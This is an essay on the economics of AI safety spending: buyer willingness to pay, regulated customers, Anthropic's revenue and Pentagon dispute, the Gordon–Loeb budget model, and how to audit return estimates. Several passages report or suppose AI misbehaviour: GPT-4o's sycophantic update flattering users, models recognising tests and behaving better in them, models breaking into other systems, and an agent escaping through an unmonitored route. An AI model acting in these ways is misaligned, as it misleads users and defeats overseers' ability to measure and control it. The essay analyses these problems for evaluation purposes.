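A firm that wants to charge more for a safer product needs to know how much more buyers would pay for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked individuals what they would pay for AI agents that do everyday tasks. The median answer for help at work was $8.99 a month. A one-unit rise in the study's measure of trust in AI multiplied the odds that a person would pay a monthly fee by 1.52, which would raise the share of people willing to pay from 40%, for example, to about 50%.

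Greater trust did not significantly change how much willing buyers would pay. If this holds for real purchases, safety should bring a firm more customers at the same price, and a forecast that adds a safety premium to every existing subscription will be too high. However, people who already like AI may both trust it and pay for it, so making a product safer may not have the same effect.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) tested a more specific promise by letting people in an experiment bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value, and people who chose the personalised AI service bid above that value. The paper suggests that this gives providers a strong incentive to invest in data security, but notes that the label removed all uncertainty, which few real labels could do.

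Businesses may behave differently, because the person who chooses the product is spending the company's money and may lose their job if it goes wrong. A choice experiment can estimate what businesses would pay for safety. Researchers show purchasing managers pairs of products that differ in price and safety, then work out what price cut would change their choices as much as a given safety improvement. For example, if halving the rate of harmful errors attracts as many extra buyers as cutting the yearly price by $30,000, the managers value the improvement at $30,000 a year. The real figure is likely to be lower, since nobody in the experiment has to pay.

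Company surveys are easier to find, and they usually report favorable results. EY, a firm that sells advice on governing AI, surveyed 975 senior executives at large companies in 21 countries for its 2025 *Responsible AI Pulse* survey. Companies that monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely than the others to report better revenue growth. This figure is relative, so if 50% of the other companies reported better growth, 67% of the monitoring companies did.

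The survey does not show that monitoring raised anyone's revenue, because well-run companies may be more likely both to monitor their AI and to grow. For example, there might be 100 well-run companies, of which 80 monitor their AI, and 100 badly run ones, of which 20 do. If sales grew at 60% of the well-run companies and 30% of the badly run ones, whether or not they monitored, then 54 of the 100 companies that monitor would grow (48 well-run and six badly run), compared with 36 of the 100 that don't. The survey would find that monitoring companies were 50% more likely to grow.

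Growth might also come before monitoring, because a company whose AI products sell well has more to monitor and more money to do it with. The executives who answer have often approved the spending themselves. A provider could get much better evidence by offering a new safeguard to a random half of its eligible customers for six months and comparing how much each half buys.

### Access to regulated buyers

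Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't buy a product unless it meets their rules, so a safeguard can win or lose the sale. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days, because skilled attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that regulated firms could not adopt the models under this rule and that Microsoft restricted their use internally.

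Anthropic listed its data retention rule as a business risk in its prospectus, especially if other providers stopped keeping data. OpenAI had already announced a no-retention option in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The rule is among the possible reasons thezvi gives for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

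Anthropic then redesigned the safeguard with more than 100 customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new system, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated monitoring still looks for misuse, but it sends warnings to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to read the data. One customer said the safeguards would let it use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose which customer comments to include in its announcement, but this one describes a sale that would not otherwise have happened.

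Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, so any return has to come from extra use of its models. It should measure that use against what it would have sold if it had never kept the data. By that measure the return may be close to zero, because some of the new sales only recover those that the first version drove away. These customers also wanted protection for their own data, but the 30-day rule mainly protected other people from attackers, and regulated buyers were willing to go without the model to avoid it.

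### Permission and hiring

A government can also decide whether a model goes on sale, as it did with Fable 5 in June. To value safety work that makes approval more likely, a firm can multiply the increase in probability by the cost of a delay. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost $1.2 billion. If better testing raises the chance of an on-time release from 90% to 95%, the testing is worth $60 million. The change in probability is mostly guesswork, since governments have blocked very few models.

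Safety work may also make hiring easier. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic in May 2024 after complaining that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. A firm could estimate the effect from its own job offers. If 50 researchers each accept $200,000 a year less than rivals offered because they approve of the firm's safety work, the firm saves $10 million a year. But some of them will have joined to work on safety, and the firm saves money on those people only if it wanted to hire them for that work.

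### Anthropic's sales

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether a focus on safety helps a company sell its products, because it has built its public image on caution and its sales have grown fast. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was roughly 13 times that of a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The Indian Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from just over 950 the year before.

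Product quality explains most of this growth better than reputation does. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. If this figure and the 13-fold growth cover roughly the same revenue, existing customers supplied about 70% of the total. A reputation for safety could help win a first contract, but a company is unlikely to use a model nine times as much because its maker is careful. It might do so because the model had become good at programming. Reputation could still contribute if it makes a customer such as a bank willing to move from harmless tasks to sensitive ones.

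The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's prospectus on how companies adopt Claude. According to the prospectus, individuals who "experience Claude’s value firsthand" recommend it at work, and its use then spreads to teams and whole organisations. This account doesn't mention safety, and Anthropic would have good reason to mention it if safety were bringing in customers.

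The slow third quarter fits the same explanation. thezvi blamed the slowdown partly on weaker models and expected sales to recover because he considered the new Opus 5.5 the best model available. But Anthropic's reputation also changed over the summer because its models broke into other organisations' systems, so the quarter's sales can't separate the effects of model quality and reputation. Anthropic could separate them by checking how often it won contracts when buyers rated its model and a competitor's as equally capable.

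Anthropic's willingness to spend on safety doesn't show that the spending brings in revenue, because the company may fund safety work that it never expects to earn back. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of other people its conduct affects. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, but that warning is about losing sales after an accident, not about whether caution attracts new ones.

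### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because of its limits on how Claude can be used. The two had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that stops military contractors from using Claude, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over 'supply chain risk' designation*.

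Anthropic sued in March, and its executives gave the court estimates of the damage. Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* includes these:

| Business affected | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | more than $150 million a year |
| Expected sales through a partner that switched to a rival model | more than $100 million |
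| Disrupted talks with financial institutions | about $180 million in total |
| One paused contract | $15 million |
| One contract that a financial technology company halved | $5 million |

These figures can't be summed into a total loss, because some are yearly, others cover a whole contract, and Anthropic might never have won the business it was still negotiating. Its finance chief put the harm to 2026 revenue at anywhere from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic tells judge billions of dollars at stake*. The company was trying to persuade a judge to act quickly, so the estimates are probably high.

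A loss of $2 billion would be hard to see in the results, because it would be about 6% of revenue for the first nine months of the year and sales were growing fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in the dispute in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

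Anthropic may also have gained from refusing, but it had no reason to tell the judge about any gains. Dozens of AI researchers at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting it, which suggests that its stand could help with hiring, though signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. Some customers may have trusted it more for refusing, but there is no count of them to compare with the more than 100 business customers who contacted the company with doubts about continuing to work with it. The known losses are therefore a poor estimate of the net effect, but the unmeasured gains would have to be very large for the refusal to be profitable within the year.

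### When buyers can't see safety

Even a buyer who wants a safer model may not pay for one, because it is hard to tell which model is safer. The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Sellers know whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon"), but buyers don't, so they offer a price based on the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they leave the market, the average gets worse and the price falls further.

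The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose half the models on sale are safe and worth $100,000 a year to a buyer, and the rest are unsafe and worth $60,000. A safe model costs $90,000 to supply and an unsafe one $50,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $80,000, the average value. Providers of safe models would lose $10,000 on every sale, so they stop selling or stop spending on safety. Buyers realise only unsafe models are left and pay no more than $60,000. Every buyer would have paid $95,000 for a model they knew was safe, and its provider would have made a $5,000 profit.

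Buyers can learn about a model's safety by testing it before they sign, asking other customers about it and reading about its accidents. These checks reveal common faults, such as wrong answers, which appear within days, but they don't work for a disaster with a 1% chance each year, because most unsafe models, like safe ones, will go years without one. Firms can therefore expect customers to reward reliability much more than protection against rare catastrophes.

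An audit helps if few enough unsafe models pass it. Suppose in the example that an audit costs the provider $2,000 per contract and every safe model passes. If 10% of unsafe models also pass, about 91% of certified models are safe, and buyers will pay up to about $96,400. That covers the $92,000 cost of supplying and auditing a safe model. If 30% of unsafe models pass, only 77% of certified models are safe, and buyers will pay at most about $90,800. Safe providers then lose money again, even though most unsafe models fail the audit.

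A provider that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and buyers who suspect this will trust the auditor's certificate less. The provider can instead promise to compensate customers for a serious failure. If the promised payment is $1 million, the average yearly cost is $10,000 for a provider with a 1% annual chance of failure and $50,000 for one with a 5% chance. Unsafe providers would find that promise too expensive to copy, as long as customers believe providers could pay.

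## Calculating the return and setting a budget

A firm that has estimated the losses its safety work prevents and the sales it brings in still has to decide how much to spend. Each extra dollar usually buys less safety than the one before, so at some point further spending costs more than it saves.

Consider an illustrative AI firm with invented numbers. It faces the $1 billion and $41 billion incidents from the earlier table, which have a combined chance of 10% a year and an average cost of $5 billion. Its expected loss is therefore $500 million a year. If it spends a further z million dollars a year on safety, the chance of an incident falls to:

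S(z) = 10% / (0.02z + 1)

The first $50 million cuts the chance from 10% to 5%, but the next $50 million lowers it only to 3.3%, because the firm fixes the easiest faults first. For simplicity, we assume the spending reduces the chance of each incident by the same proportion and brings in no new customers.

| Yearly spending | Chance of an incident | Avoided loss | Net benefit | Return ratio | Loss avoided by the last dollar |
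|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | 8.3% | $83M | $73M | 733% | $6.94 |
| $50M | 5.0% | $250M | $200M | 400% | $2.50 |
| $108M | 3.2% | $342M | $234M | 216% | $1.00 |
| $200M | 2.0% | $400M | $200M | 100% | $0.40 |
| $450M | 1.0% | $450M | $0 | 0% | $0.10 |

### Which measure suits which decision

Net benefit is the best measure for setting the size of a budget, because it is the money the firm gains. Here it peaks at $234 million, when the firm spends about $108 million.

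The return ratio, which cybersecurity specialists call return on security investment, is highest for the smallest budget in the table. A manager who tried to maximise it would spend $10 million or less and leave the firm with a more than 8% chance of an incident. Raising the budget from $50 million to $108 million cuts the ratio from 400% to 216%, but the extra $58 million avoids $92 million of losses, so the firm is $34 million better off.

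Carfora and Orlando (2024), in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, found the same pattern using records of real data breaches. They simulated millions of possible years for a typical US business and estimated that it would lose an average of $23,647 a year. Spending $1,182 gave a return of 609% and a net benefit of $7,199. Spending $5,103 lowered the return to 232% but raised the net benefit to $11,815, the highest possible.

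The ratio is more useful when a department has a fixed sum to divide among small projects. If it has $20 million left, two $10 million projects that each avoid $40 million of losses are better than one $20 million project that avoids $60 million. Ranking by ratio correctly puts the small projects, which return 300% each, ahead of the large one, which returns 200%.

A firm that already has a budget can use the marginal return to decide whether to change it. At $50 million, the last dollar avoids $2.50 of losses, so the firm should spend more. At $200 million, the last dollar avoids only 40 cents. The firm has lost money on every dollar after the first $108 million, even though its return ratio is still 100%.

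When managers can't agree on what an incident would cost, they can compare safeguards by cost per unit of risk removed. Suppose a filter costs $12 million and lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 1.5 percentage points, while extra testing costs $20 million and lowers it by two points. The filter costs $8 million per point and the testing costs $10 million, so the filter is the better first purchase whether an incident would cost $1 billion or $5 billion. The comparison works only if both safeguards prevent the same kind of incident, because a one-point reduction in the chance of the $41 billion incident is worth 41 times as much as the same reduction for the $1 billion one.

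Net present value is the net benefit over several years, with later amounts discounted. It suits spending that lasts, such as a testing laboratory.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

The method behind the $108 million budget comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which models how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. In the model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. AI accidents may not involve an attacker, so for them v can be the yearly chance of an incident and L its cost.

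The firm chooses z to minimise its remaining expected loss plus its spending:

total cost = S(z)L + z

This is the same as maximising net benefit, because the original expected loss, vL, is fixed. The total is lowest where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−S′(z)L = 1

Here S′(z) is the slope of S, or how fast the chance changes as spending rises. For the curve S(z) = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is, the condition becomes αvL = (αz + 1)². Solving for z gives the best budget:

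z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

The illustrative firm has α = 0.02 and vL = 500, so αvL is 10. The square root of 10 is about 3.162. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.02 gives about 108.

Sales are easy to add to this calculation. If each dollar of safety spending also brought in 20 cents of profit from new customers, its net cost to the firm would be 80 cents. The firm should then keep spending until the last dollar avoids 80 cents of losses, which raises the best budget to about $127 million.

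Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that the optimal budget is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. They proved it for two families of curves. The first is v/(αz + 1)^β, which includes the illustrative firm's curve (β = 1). A firm in this family should spend at most (β/(β + 1))^(β+1) of its expected loss. This limit is 25% when β is 1 and 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 37% as β grows. The illustrative firm's $108 million is 22% of its expected loss.

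For the second family, v^(αz+1), the best budget does not always rise with the risk. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, the firm should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. At the high end, each dollar reduces the risk too little to be worth spending. Gordon and Loeb illustrate this with a plan to sell part of a company, where so many people know about the plan that even slight secrecy would cost too much.

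Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, credit the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov with extending the 37% result to many more curves. It holds whenever each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage as the dollar before, or by a smaller one. Mathematicians call such a curve log-convex, and the proof is short:

1. Let h be the rate at which the last dollar of the best budget cuts the remaining risk, as a fraction of that risk. That dollar saves exactly one dollar, so the remaining expected loss must be 1/h.
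2. Every earlier dollar cut the risk at a rate of at least h. The original expected loss, vL, must therefore have been at least e^(hz*) times the remaining loss, or e^(hz*)/h.
3. Dividing z* by vL gives a share of at most hz* × e^(−hz*). An expression of the form x × e^(−x) is never larger than 1/e, which it reaches when x is 1.

The 37% is an upper limit, but a manager could easily mistake it for a target. If the illustrative firm spent 37% of its expected loss, or $184 million, its net benefit would be about $25 million lower than with the best budget.

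The 37% ceiling also gives a rough way to check what a firm's budget implies about its expected losses. On the illustrative assumptions used earlier, Anthropic's safety research would use about $440 million of computing power a year. If that were the best budget for avoiding Anthropic's own losses and the ceiling held, the company would have to expect losses of at least $1.2 billion a year without the research. Anthropic might well expect that much, or it might be spending partly for other people's benefit.

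### Where the 37% limit fails

The limit does not hold for every curve that meets Gordon and Loeb's basic conditions, a question they had raised themselves. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, though these changed several of the model's assumptions. Willemson kept the assumptions and found curves for which the best budget is close to 50% of the expected loss.

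His curves have the form v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the amount that removes the risk completely. He adjusted the far end of each curve so that a little risk always remains, as the original model requires. In the limiting case, where b is $500 million and k is 2, the illustrative firm's best budget is $250 million, half of its expected loss. If the model also allows the curvature to change suddenly, the best budget can get arbitrarily close to 100% of the expected loss. The net benefit then shrinks towards zero, because a firm can never avoid more than its whole expected loss.

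On these curves, each dollar cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the dollar before. This could happen with AI agents. If a firm monitors nine of the ten routes out of an agent's test environment, the agent may find the tenth, so monitoring that last route may remove most of the remaining danger.

Start-up costs can also push the best budget above 37%. Suppose the illustrative firm has to build a $100 million monitoring system before any other spending works. Its best total budget is then $208 million, or 42% of its expected loss, and the net benefit is still $134 million. If the system cost more than $234 million, the firm would do better to spend nothing.

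Some safeguards come only in large steps. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) studies a planned Japanese scheme that will give companies three, four or five stars for their security. A company that spends beyond the three-star standard earns no extra star until it reaches the fourth, so it has to compare a few separate options instead of adjusting its budget dollar by dollar. An AI firm faces a similar choice if a regulator will approve a model only after a complete set of tests. A $300 million package that removed the whole $500 million expected loss would be worth buying, even though it would cost 60% of that loss.

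Attackers also respond to safeguards. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much effort to spend. The defender's best spending is then generally well above the amount in the original model, and it can jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes. This matters for deliberate misuse because people who want a chatbot's help with a cyberattack will look for ways around a new filter. A safeguard known to be strong may instead deter them. In an earlier model by Matsuura, which the Japanese study builds on, a strong enough deterrent effect justifies heavy spending even on very vulnerable systems.

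Gordon, Loeb and Zhou have since applied the model to cyberattacks that use AI. They say the budget "generally" should not exceed 37% of the expected loss (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting*, 2026). The word "generally" is sensible because the rule has exceptions, and AI safety has many of the features that break it, including large start-up costs and attackers who adapt. A safety budget above 37% of expected loss deserves a closer look, but it isn't necessarily too large.

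### When the inputs are uncertain

A real firm would have to guess v, L and α, which the example treats as known exactly. But moderate errors in the expected loss cost the firm little. If the illustrative firm's true expected loss is $1 billion instead of $500 million, its best budget is $174 million, and spending $108 million instead leaves it only $27 million a year worse off. If the true figure is $250 million, the best budget is $62 million, and spending $108 million leaves the firm about $14 million a year worse off.

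Large mistakes in estimating the expected loss matter more, and underestimates are worse than overestimates. If the true expected loss is ten times the firm's estimate, the $108 million budget leaves the firm $739 million a year worse off than the best budget would. If the true loss is a tenth of the estimate, the best choice would have been no additional spending, and the firm is $74 million a year worse off. A firm that thinks these two errors equally likely should therefore spend more than the budget calculated from its central estimate.

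If a firm is unsure of its expected loss, it should use the probability-weighted average of the possible values, not the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the expected loss is $250 million and a 10% chance that it is $2.75 billion. The average is $500 million, so the best budget is still $108 million, even though the firm will probably find that $62 million would have been enough.

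Multiplying an average v by an average L can also give the wrong answer, because more capable models may be both more likely to cause an incident and more damaging when they do. For example, suppose the firm is equally likely to face a 5% chance of a $2 billion loss or a 15% chance of an $8 billion loss. The average chance is 10% and the average loss is $5 billion, which multiply to $500 million. But the average expected loss is $650 million, and the best budget is $130 million.

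The productivity of spending affects the budget less than one might expect:

| α | Spending that halves the risk | Best budget | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $500M | $0 | $0 |
| 0.004 | $250M | $104M | $43M |
| 0.008 | $125M | $125M | $125M |
| 0.02 | $50M | $108M | $234M |
| 0.04 | $25M | $87M | $301M |

A firm needs less safety spending when that spending is very productive, and gains too little from it to justify spending much more when it is unproductive. The best budget therefore stays between $87 million and $125 million as α rises from 0.004 to 0.04, but the net benefit rises sevenfold. A firm can set a reasonable budget while still knowing very little about its return.

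A firm could estimate α from its near misses. If dangerous actions by its agents fell by half after it spent another $50 million, α would be about 0.02. This assumes that serious incidents fall in the same proportion as minor ones. That may be optimistic, because safeguards usually catch familiar faults more easily than new ones.

The shape of the curve also matters. If each dollar cut the remaining risk by the same percentage, starting from the same rate as in the example, the best budget would be $115 million, only $7 million more than before, but the remaining chance of an incident would be 1% instead of 3.2%. Because incidents are so rare, the firm could spend either amount for decades without finding out which curve applied.

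### Spending that lasts several years

Some safeguards keep working for years after a firm pays for them. To compare their costs and benefits, the firm discounts each year's amount:

net present value = sum over years of (benefit in year t − cost in year t) / (1 + r)^t

The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the firm could earn on its money elsewhere. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $150 million now and avoids $70 million of expected losses at the end of each of the next three years. Without discounting, the firm gains $60 million. At a 10% discount rate the gain is $24 million, and at 20% the firm loses about $2.5 million. Fast-growing AI firms often have very profitable uses for their money, so they should use a high rate, which lowers the calculated return on safety work whose benefits take years to arrive.

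Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, extend the Gordon–Loeb model to safeguards that wear out gradually. If a safeguard loses a fraction δ of its value each year, owning a dollar's worth of it costs r + δ a year. For the illustrative firm's curve, the best total value of safeguards to own is:

K* = (√(αvL/(r + δ)) − 1) / α

The original formula is the special case where r + δ equals 1, for example when a safeguard is worthless after a year and the discount rate is zero. If instead r is 10% and δ is 30%, the firm should own $200 million of safeguards, which lower the chance of an incident to 2%. They cost $80 million a year: $60 million for upkeep and $20 million that the money could have earned elsewhere. The firm is safer than with the $108 million yearly budget, and it pays less.

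For such safeguards, the 37% limit applies to the yearly cost, not the purchase price. The yearly cost here is 16% of one year's expected loss, which is within the limit. A manager who used the $200 million purchase price instead would get 40% and wrongly reject the safeguard.

Krutilla and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity assets typically lose between 10% and 33% of their value a year, based mainly on how often firms replace computer equipment. AI safeguards may lose value faster, since a filter trained to catch one model's dangerous answers may need rebuilding for the next. If δ were 80%, the firm should own only $117 million of safeguards. Research that still applies to later models loses value more slowly, and it may also be worth more than the formula gives because it gives the firm better choices later.

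The formula also assumes that the expected loss is the same every year. That loss will probably grow if AI systems become more capable and do more work unsupervised, so the firm should recalculate its budget with each new model.

### A loss that could end the firm

A 1% chance of losing $41 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $410 million, but a firm that can easily pay $410 million might not survive losing $41 billion. Gordon and Loeb exclude such losses from their model because it assumes that the firm cares only about averages.

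If an incident would bankrupt the firm, the owners lose all its future profits. Suppose the illustrative firm can raise $30 billion in an emergency, and its future profits are worth $100 billion today. The rarer incident would then bankrupt the firm and cost its owners $100 billion instead of $41 billion. Expected loss rises from $500 million to $1.09 billion a year, and the best budget rises from $108 million to $183 million.

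Even with the right cost, an average hides how likely the firm is to fail. The next table goes back to the original figures and shows the chance of the $41 billion incident at four budgets:

| Yearly spending | Net benefit | Chance in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 1% | 9.6% |
| $108M | $234M | 0.32% | 3.1% |
| $200M | $200M | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| $450M | $0 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

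Spending $200 million instead of $108 million reduces the firm's net benefit by $34 million a year and cuts its ten-year chance of ruin by about a third. Many boards would accept that trade, but fewer would cut the chance to 1%, because doing so would use up the whole net benefit. A board can choose the highest chance of ruin it will accept, then find the cheapest way to stay below it.

Shareholders and employees may disagree on that limit. A shareholder who owns small stakes in hundreds of companies can treat the failure of one as an ordinary loss and may prefer the $108 million budget. Employees whose jobs and savings depend on the firm have good reason to prefer a larger budget.

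Gordon and Loeb expect a firm's best budget to rise the more it dislikes risk. This is usually reasonable but isn't guaranteed, because safety spending rarely removes the risk completely. If the incident happens anyway, the firm has less money left to cover the loss.

Banks often judge extreme losses by value at risk, the loss that a firm will exceed in no more than a chosen share of years. Carfora and Orlando applied it to their typical business, with that share set at 5%. Their figures imply that even with the best budget, the business could lose about $38,500 in a bad year, more than its average loss with no extra security. They conclude that a firm worried about extreme losses may want to spend more than the amount that maximises net benefit.

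When the worst event is very rare, value at risk depends heavily on the chosen share of years. At the $108 million budget, the illustrative firm has an incident in 3.2% of years, so its value at risk is zero at the 5% level and $1 billion at the 1% level. The $41 billion loss appears only when the firm considers the worst 0.3% of years or fewer.

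## Checking a calculation for errors

The people who calculate a firm's return on safety spending often work for the managers whose budgets depend on the result. Board members, investors and auditors can't redo the engineering behind the figures, but they can find most of the common errors by asking for a few records.

### Gains with numbers and risks without

A firm about to release a model can measure many of the gains within days, because user tests show whether people like the model and use it more. A harm that builds up over months may have no number, and if its cell in the spreadsheet is left blank, the total counts it as zero.

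OpenAI made this mistake in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the reward signal that had kept the model from being sycophantic, or too eager to please.

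Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in a small A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of everyone else. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the pre-release tests measured it. The company weighed the good results against the few testers' unease and released the update.

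OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company later described the release as "the wrong call". It promised to block future launches if testers' assessments were negative enough, even if the A/B tests looked good.

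The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded. People often like a flattering answer when they read it, and any harm comes later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Small tests also miss rare harms. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 (an invented rate), a test on 10,000 people has a 90% chance of finding no case, but a release to 100 million people would harm about 1,000.

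A reviewer who finds a risk with no probability attached can calculate how likely it would have to be to reverse the decision. Suppose an update should bring in $20 million of profit a year and a bad release would cost $400 million. A 5% chance of a bad release cancels the whole gain. Two more weeks of testing would forgo less than $1 million of profit, so the extra testing is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by at least 0.2 percentage points and costs little to run. Managers often can't say whether a risk is 1% or 3%, but they may be able to say whether it is above 5%.

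### Scores that improve when safety doesn't

Once a firm rewards people for improving a metric, the metric becomes less reliable, because they can often improve it without improving what it is supposed to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A team whose bonus depends on a safety test can train the model on questions like those in the test, drop the hardest questions or report the best of several attempts.

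Penalties can distort a measure too. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine's 2012 testimony to a committee of the US Congress, gives an example. In the late 1980s the federal workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, fined a few large factories millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records. Very large factories then reported more than twice as many injuries as before, relative to their size, because they had started recording them properly. A better detector raises an AI firm's count of near misses in the same way.

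A distorted score can greatly change the calculated return. The illustrative firm believes that its first $50 million of safety spending halves the chance of an incident, from 10% to 5%, for a net benefit of $200 million. Suppose it believes this because failures in its tests halved, but half of that improvement came from training on questions similar to those in the tests. The spending then reduces the chance only to 7.5%, and the net benefit is $75 million.

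Models can also distort the scores by recognising a test and behaving better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models' possible awareness of tests is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate is 1%. A successor that is no safer in use but recognises 90% of the tests would have a measured rate of 0.2%.

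To detect both problems, a reviewer can ask for results on tests the training team has never seen and for the rate of similar failures in real use. If the score improved only on the old tests, the firm has little evidence that the model became safer. A model is less likely to classify real use as a test, but records of that use leave out any failures the firm's monitors miss.

Surveys of staff can be just as misleading. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought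 the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% had to choose the same option. If the event would cost a firm $5 billion, that answer is consistent with any expected loss below $2.5 billion.

Five employees gave higher answers at first. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any such field after months of public use.

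Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, though it let METR publish without redactions. A reader should ask whether the firm could have suppressed a bad review, because if it could, only good reviews may appear. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had even less outside scrutiny at first. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance, could request an external review but had not done so.

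### Results without a comparison group

Firms often add a safeguard after a bad month and credit it with the better month that follows. Suppose a firm's agents usually cause about 20 near misses a month. In July they cause 35, the firm buys a new monitor, and in August they cause 21. The firm can report a 40% fall, but August was no better than an ordinary month. To measure the monitor's effect, the firm needs to know how many near misses would have happened in August without it.

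Workplace safety offers a good example of how to find out. Inspectors usually visit workplaces that have had accidents, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others would make inspections appear to cause injuries. But from 1996 to 2006, California's regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used these random inspections to compare 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. They measured injuries from insurance claims rather than the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs.

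Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The average firm had injury claims of $25,253 a year, so a 26% cut saved about $33,000 over five years. Levine added $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for each dollar of claims, which raised the saving to between $98,000 and $197,000. At least two-thirds of this total is indirect costs, which Levine estimated using a ratio from a survey of executives. If costs had fallen only as much as the number of injuries, the direct saving would have been about $12,000.

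The study found no clear effect on sales. It estimated a rise of 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so it doesn't prove that safety was free. The researchers also did not measure what firms spent on fixing hazards, so the savings are not net of that spending.

The comparison group wasn't random either. The researchers did not know which firms had entered the draw and lost, so they had to find similar firms. For this reason the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as "moderate".

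A later study covered 13,251 workplaces entered in a true lottery for federal inspections. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded it, inspections cut serious injuries by 4% over about four years, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is probably too low because it doesn't adjust for the 24% of workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected within three years anyway. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated a 9% fall over five years. Even with a lottery and thousands of workplaces, the estimated benefit can more than double depending on the period and the method.

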